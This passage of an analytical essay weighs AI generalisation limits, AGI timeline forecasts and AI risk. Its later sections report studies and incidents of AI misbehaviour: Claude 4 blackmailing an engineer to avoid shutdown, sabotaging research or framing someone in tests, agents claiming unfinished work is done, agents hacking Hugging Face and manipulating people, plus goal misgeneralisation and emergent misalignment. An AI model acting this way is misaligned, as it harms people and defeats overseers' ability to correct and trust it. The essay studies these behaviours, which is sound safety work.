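The constant rate gives an 80% horizon almost twice as long as the one METR estimated. A κ of 0.67, well within Hamilton's range, matches METR's estimate. So Ord's first model overestimated success on short tasks and underestimated it on long ones. The last two rows give different success rates for nine-hour tasks, even though they match at both 50% and 80%, so forecasts for much longer or shorter tasks depend heavily on the choice of curve.

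The failure rate can decline because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if agents don't become steadier as they work. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the model, the length of the task and luck.

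Luck therefore explains only part of the failures. Voting can correct random slips, as it did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, but more attempts would have done little for the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. One would expect systematic failures if a model lacks a particular skill or cannot combine two skills it has. METR's data don't show which of these happened, because they record only whether the agent succeeded.

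### Whether practice on checkable tasks transfers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made models much better at programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. How far the gains spread to other tasks depends partly on what models learn from this training.

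Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given many attempts, often hundreds.

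Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training makes it solve eight of them every time and the other two never, its score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 80%, while its score with 256 attempts falls from about 100% to 80%. The model has learned no new solutions, but it has become far more consistent, which is what most users need. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and to models adapting to their mistakes.

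*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can also teach new combinations. The researchers first taught a language model invented functions that transform strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did. They then withheld the definitions and rewarded the model for correctly applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this and also improved on longer chains than any in the reinforcement learning. The skill carried over to a different kind of problem, provided the model already knew that problem's basic operations. Training the model on the same data to predict the text of correct solutions had none of these effects.

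The two results are compatible. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning can succeed just by making the right answer more common, and many of Yue's test problems were of this kind. The model had more to learn in the experiment with invented functions, because it knew the individual functions but could rarely chain them. That experiment also showed more transfer than Wang and colleagues found in their network that chained facts, although their network had to answer without writing out steps.

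Both studies used problems with checkable answers, so neither shows whether such training improves judgement. In METR's November tests, which address this more directly, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Some ability seems to transfer, or developers have found other ways to train it, but models' judgement still lags well behind their programming.

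### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

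A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that progress extends beyond puzzles and code, but Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it matched professionals on only about one project in five. Learning the rules of a small game quickly is evidently not enough to produce work a client would accept.

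Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures from its research staff, who give agents tasks from their daily work. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

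These rates are well below what we would expect from METR's horizons. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those Naam derived from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the extrapolations rely on a general index of capabilities, not on direct measurements of each model. But a gap in this direction is expected, because a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project.

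It is less clear whether performance on real work is also improving more slowly. Using GPT-5's curve again, the rise from 23% to 46% would mean that the horizon of OpenAI's models doubled about every 3.8 months, close to METR's rate. Naam found much slower growth at 80% success between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Both could be true if the range of tasks agents can do is growing faster than their reliability on those tasks, which is what Rabanser and colleagues found with earlier models.

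The figures also depend on which tasks people hand over. Researchers may assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some progress. They may also avoid work they expect an agent to get wrong, which would raise the success rate. An earlier OpenAI report from September left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, as the newsletter The Rundown AI notes. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An agent that needs help can still save its user hours of work, but only if someone notices the problem and is available to help.

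### Judging research proposals

A researcher who picks a poor project can waste months, however well an agent carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers judged the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Estimated agreement among people was 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

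Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in most runs, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance, and the rerun is not good evidence that models have become worse. It does suggest that large gains in programming and mathematics have brought little or no gain on this test.

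A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test gave neither side a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable used very little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve the models' scores, but it might also change the experts' minds. Nobody has carried out both projects in each pair to find out which was better. Developers who want to train this skill by reinforcement learning face the same problem, since they would have to wait months for a result or reward the model for agreeing with experts who may be wrong.

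## What the limits imply for when general intelligence arrives

Two researchers can agree on everything current AI systems fail at and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because their forecasts also depend on whether they think AGI needs the missing abilities and how long they think developing them will take.

### From a limit to a date

Some researchers conclude that overcoming the limits will take a new idea, so AGI is a long way off. LeCun's claim that language models need a major redesign and Marcus's case for symbolic machinery both point toward this conclusion. But it also depends on the new idea being hard to find, which usually gets much less argument than the claim that the idea is necessary. Some redesigns are quick, like the voting program that Meyerson and colleagues added to a small language model the year after LeCun's talk. Sutskever also thinks that current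 methods lack a principle that people have, but this delays AGI only if nobody is close to finding it.

Others expect more training to close the gap, which would mean AGI is near. That would require developers to train models on the remaining kinds of work as they did on programming, which is harder for work such as lawsuits that can't be repeated thousands of times. The pace of progress would also have to last. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, at least one of three things must be true: benchmarks can saturate without AGI, the rapid doubling of time horizons is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Some benchmarks clearly can saturate before AGI, as the ARC-AGI-3 games did while the best agents still fell short on most freelance projects.

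One can also accept the limits and still expect AGI soon, because systems that fall short of AGI might automate AI research and so find whatever is missing. Much of this research suits such systems because it leaves plenty of records, agents can repeat most small experiments, and a score often comes back within hours. A model that misjudges record-breaking storms could still be good at AI research. The argument does not require full automation. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

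However, the argument assumes that AI systems can find the fix without already having the ability they lack. If they are weak at inventing new concepts and the fix is a new concept, faster research may mostly produce better versions of the same systems.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Let a be the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 if no limit stands in the way, and q the chance that one does. If there is such a limit, suppose that someone has to find a fix by the end of 2029, to leave two years for putting it to use, and that each of the three years until then has the same chance r of producing one. If all these chances are independent, the probability of AGI by the end of 2031 is

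$$P = a\,[1 - q(1-r)^3].$$

The product q(1 − r)³ is the chance that the limit binds and nobody finds a fix in time. The table uses a = 70%, and all of its input probabilities are invented.

| Chance that a limit binds | Fix has a 2% chance per year | Fix has a 10% chance per year | Fix has a 40% chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 37% | 44% | 62% |
| 80% | 17% | 29% | 58% |

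Someone who is 80% sure that a limit binds but expects a quick fix reaches a forecast of 58%. Someone who is only 20% sure, but expects fixes at a rate of 10% a year, reaches 60%, so very different assumptions can give nearly the same forecast. The experiments on generalisation are mostly evidence about q, the probability that the limit binds. Raising q from 20% to 80% lowers the forecast by about 40 percentage points if fixes are rare, but by only 9 if they are common. Evidence of failure therefore has little effect on the forecast of someone who expects quick fixes.

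Automated research would raise the chance of finding a fix in time. If AI doubles the speed of the search, three years of research would cover what would otherwise take six. With an 80% chance that a limit binds and a 10% chance of a fix per year of ordinary research, the probability of AGI rises from 29% to 40%. Research at four times the speed would raise it to 54%. These estimates assume that AI speeds up the search for a new idea as much as it speeds up the rest of the work, which is doubtful.

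### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

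The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

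Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public statements had also been slightly more reassuring than its private figures. The public version of its August report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

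Evidence about individual researchers is less useful, because writing code faster doesn't necessarily mean making progress faster. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The Decoder reports. In March, 130 of its employees estimated how much one model had multiplied their output, and the median estimate was four times.

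Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the eightfold figure still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding then took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work is not such a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is worth less. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's post described the second case at their own company, which could test more product ideas more cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

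Surveys give lower figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent estimated that AI tools had changed the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures. A controlled trial would be better, but METR's has become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) explained that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who remained had probably gained less from AI than those who refused.

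### Choosing which experiments to run

Faster coding doesn't remove the need to decide what to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. It has eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designs experiments, which the same AI coding agent always runs, and then interprets the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best of them.

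If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores rose more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. So models have rapidly become better at reaching a good result with little computing power, but less rapidly at going far beyond it. The final score may matter more for a search that needs a new idea.

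Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which the research group AI Futures Project built for forecasting. The model's estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that their eight tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the trend since December will continue.

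### What could keep automated research slow

The TasteVal tasks came with the problem already chosen, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify. Choosing a problem is a different skill, and Baig and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at judging safety proposals. An automated laboratory that is excellent at running experiments but works on the wrong question will reach a dead end sooner, which is still somewhat useful because people can then try something else.

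Computing power is also scarce, and AI researchers spend part of every project waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose the waiting takes half of the time and AI makes the other half s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2s}},$$

which is 1.8 when s is 10 and never reaches 2. This is why the choice of experiments matters so much. If researchers also needed only 1/2.3 of the computing time, as in TasteVal, the project would go 3.7 times as fast. But an experiment on one chip may give a different answer from a run on many thousands, so the advantage may not carry over to the experiments that cost the most. Whether a finding from small models holds for large ones is itself a question of generalisation.

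Companies can buy more chips if their revenue keeps growing. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Growth can't keep accelerating this way once Anthropic earns most of the revenue.

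The hardest problem may be telling whether a fix has worked. Agents can easily work on a goal such as a lower loss on a fixed dataset, but generalising to situations nobody has thought of has no built-in measure. If a company sets thousands of agents to raise scores on tests of novelty, the systems they build will be tuned to those tests, and high scores will be weaker evidence of ability on anything else. ARC Prize has had to keep designing new puzzles for much the same reason. METR's estimate of doubled speed covers only well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about progress on generalisation.

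### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites the result in support of longer timelines. But the organisers did not ask when AGI would arrive, as AIMultiple, a technology research firm, points out. A respondent could have doubted that scaling was enough and still expected researchers to find the missing idea within two years. The result is also 21 months old, and it is unclear how much of developers' work since then counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

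The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the dates a panel gave in April and May 2026 for the arrival of AGI. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, said 2047.

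Headlines tend to omit the condition. If there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving must be later than 2050. Interpolating between the panel's figures gives a date of roughly 2057.

The panel has underestimated progress on at least one narrower question. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. In an earlier round (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved in 2026.

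Neither case shows that the panel's 2050 forecast is wrong, because answers are easiest to check in software and mathematics, while the panel's definition covers every desk job, including those where nobody knows for months whether the work was good. But the panel expected progress on the easier question to be slower than it was, which is a reason to trust its forecast on the harder one less. Its members also answered before most of the year's surprises.

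### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

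METR's report was their biggest reason. They estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which is close to the result from METR's figures if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

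Several simpler methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, since they all extend a recent burst of progress and several use data from one company. If the acceleration is 1.4x, METR's figure with all developers included, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, then the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3x. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors.

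The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published that scenario, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. Voss reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2034 in January 2026. By spring the evidence favoured earlier dates, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Voss's article still presented the 2034 date as news in October.

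The heads of two leading AI companies also think very capable AI could come soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two to three years away (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told TIME that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but now thinks it may happen. Marcus (2026) quotes Altman's remark in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* as an example of claims that journalists should question.

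Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher may well arrive before AGI, because a company could have one while AI was still poor at many other jobs. But the AI Futures Project also gives about even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Expecting that so soon after the first superhuman researcher requires believing that automated research will quickly remove whatever limits remain.

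### Chollet, Marcus and an open bet

In 2024, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into large language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). After GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His change of mind carries some weight because he had designed the test to expose a weakness he believed these systems had.

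Marcus has changed his mind much less. At a technology conference in Dubai in December 2026, he said AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). His forecast covers only 2027, so it is compatible with AGI in 2029.

Marcus also argues from the record of past forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply. Musk's record is a good reason to ignore his forecasts, but it is weak evidence against forecasters who publish their methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, has underestimated progress.

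Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they set out ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. On 2 September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. That count comes from one party to the bet, and it may be out of date, because he made it the day before OpenAI launched Astra and more than two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

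The bet runs until the end of 2027. If AI can beat top experts at almost all tasks by then, it should easily complete the tasks on Marcus's list.

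## What the limits imply for how dangerous AI is

An AI system that fails in unfamiliar situations is less able to carry out a harmful plan, but more likely to do harm by mistake. People who agree about these limits can therefore disagree about whether the limits are reassuring. The danger also depends on which parts of a system's training carry over to new situations. If its skills carry over but its intended values do not, it could do harm competently.

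### Limited ability as a protection

To cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI system would probably have to carry out a long, unfamiliar plan while people tried to stop it. If the plan has 50 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, LeCun's formula gives it about an 8% chance of success. By this argument, weak generalisation keeps AI fairly safe for now and gives people time to prepare.

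Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reached a related conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that misalignment (goals or tendencies that conflict with what the developer intended) posed a low risk of catastrophe in the models the company had in July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

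This protection lasts only as long as the limits do. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Time horizons are doubling in less than four months, so a judgement about the July models will soon be out of date.

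Unreliability also protects less when a system can keep trying. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The protection then depends on someone noticing the failures and stepping in.

Limited models have already caused incidents. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models manipulating people on the internet. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't contradict METR's judgement, but they show that a model can do serious harm well before it can do every job. They also prompted some caution, with OpenAI and Anthropic both reporting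 that they had slowed down reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### Accidents with trusted systems

Marcus has long warned that unreliable AI can do harm when people trust it in situations its training did not cover. One of his examples is a Tesla that drove into a parked private jet, an obstacle cars rarely encounter, while its owner was using a feature that summons the car in 2022.

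Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also take accidents seriously in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they focus more on the organisations that use AI. They discuss a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it could do well in testing by picking out patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

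Marcus wants AI with a different design. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can mostly handle such failures the way it handles failures of other technologies, with trials, backup systems, regulation and legal liability. They also expect these practices to protect against misaligned AI, because a system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

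That last argument holds only if good behaviour in minor work predicts good behaviour in important work. Zhao's proof shows that it need not, if the important work includes situations that never arise in the minor work. Introducing a system in stages helps by making each change smaller, but some changes can't be made gradually, such as giving an agent the password to the company's bank account.

A system that makes fewer errors can still cause more accidents if people check its work less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is wrong 10% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 95% of its errors, so 0.5% of its answers do damage. A better system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its reviewer has stopped paying close attention and catches just 30% of the errors, so 0.7% of its answers do damage. Current models have a related problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem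 pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents sometimes convince reviewers that they have finished work they have not done. It tentatively suggests that some of this comes from a general tendency to play down problems, which the models picked up in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The tendency that Redwood Research describes would be a different kind of failure from the Tesla's. The car could not handle a jet, whereas a model that plays down problems may do so very skilfully. The standard demonstration of this difference uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles.

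In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

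They call this goal misgeneralisation. A network's capabilities carry over to new conditions, but it acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. To separate this from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of the network's moves, τ. Under the first, the network is pursuing some reward R, and the moves have probability

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

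where η(R) is how plausible each reward was beforehand. Under the second, the network is following some fixed pattern of behaviour that pursues nothing, and a similar sum gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation means that the network earns little of the intended reward and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. A character that falls into the first pit looks aimless. One that clears every obstacle, passes the coin and stops at the far wall looks as if it is trying to reach the wall.

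The cause is the same as in Marcus's copying experiment, where the last digit was always 0. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the training data could not distinguish them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In a new level, the network falls if it misjudges a jump, whatever its goal is, but nothing makes it fail when it runs past the coin.

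Langosco and colleagues argue that this could be more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents, because an agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

The network went for the coin far more often when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for a network to find them anywhere in a test level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method for learning to seek the coin by continuing to train on the new levels, without any reward information from them.

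But variety has to be of the right kind. The original training levels varied in layout, which taught the network to handle new layouts but taught it nothing about coins. In another game, a network earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the network routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing. To provide the right variety, developers would have to know which features of training happen to coincide with the goal, and in complicated work there may be many.

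These networks were small and were trained only on their games. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and it could easily explain that the point of CoinRun is to get the coin. Being able to explain this does not show that it would act on what people want in new situations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a language model's values, in this case bad ones, can carry over very widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains security flaws and doesn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers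 to those questions. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. So the model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly put flaws in a user's program, and had applied it elsewhere. The effect was weaker in the other models tested.

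This complicates the claim that abilities carry over while values do not. In this experiment, a tendency spread much further than the skill the examples taught. A set of examples fits many possible characters, just as the coin at the end of the level fits two goals, and developers don't get to choose which one the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that earlier training can determine which one it learns. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing the values a model should have. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

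### Which alignment training carries over

The most detailed evidence on making good values carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model was an agent using tools. They think that without relevant training, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

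They then compared several kinds of extra training. The rates below are averages over three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 3% |
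| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of the right action alone had little effect, even when their situations closely resembled the tests, but adding good reasons to the examples made them much more effective. This fits the theory that written steps can rule out wrong rules. Many rules would produce a refusal, including "refuse when the situation looks like this one", but fewer would also produce the explanation.

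The last row is the most encouraging, because the model was trained on advising people about dilemmas, which is quite different from facing one. That model also did best overall on a broader audit. Training directly on cases like the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so it mostly made the tests less useful.

In other experiments, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI affected behaviour mainly in situations similar to those in the documents,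 and the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different documents and models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Anthropic's success depends on details that nobody fully understands.

Anthropic's researchers have not claimed to have solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller models, and did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account is probably the better guide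 to what usually happens, because Lindsey leads research into Claude's internal workings and has seen many more attempts than the successful ones in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Good behaviour in current models is also limited evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future systems.

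### Safety tests and real use

A safety test is itself an attempt to generalise from one distribution to another. If a developer could draw test cases at random from everything a model will encounter in use, 300 passes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than 1% of the time. But real use includes situations nobody thought to test, as *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* points out, and some people will try to make the model misbehave.

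The most important situations are the hardest to reproduce in a test. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it control of a real power grid, so the test has to use a fake grid. The cyclone experiment showed that a model can do well on ordinary cases and still fail on extreme ones.

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method that predicts a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment before release. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai*, the method's predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and it could measure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day.

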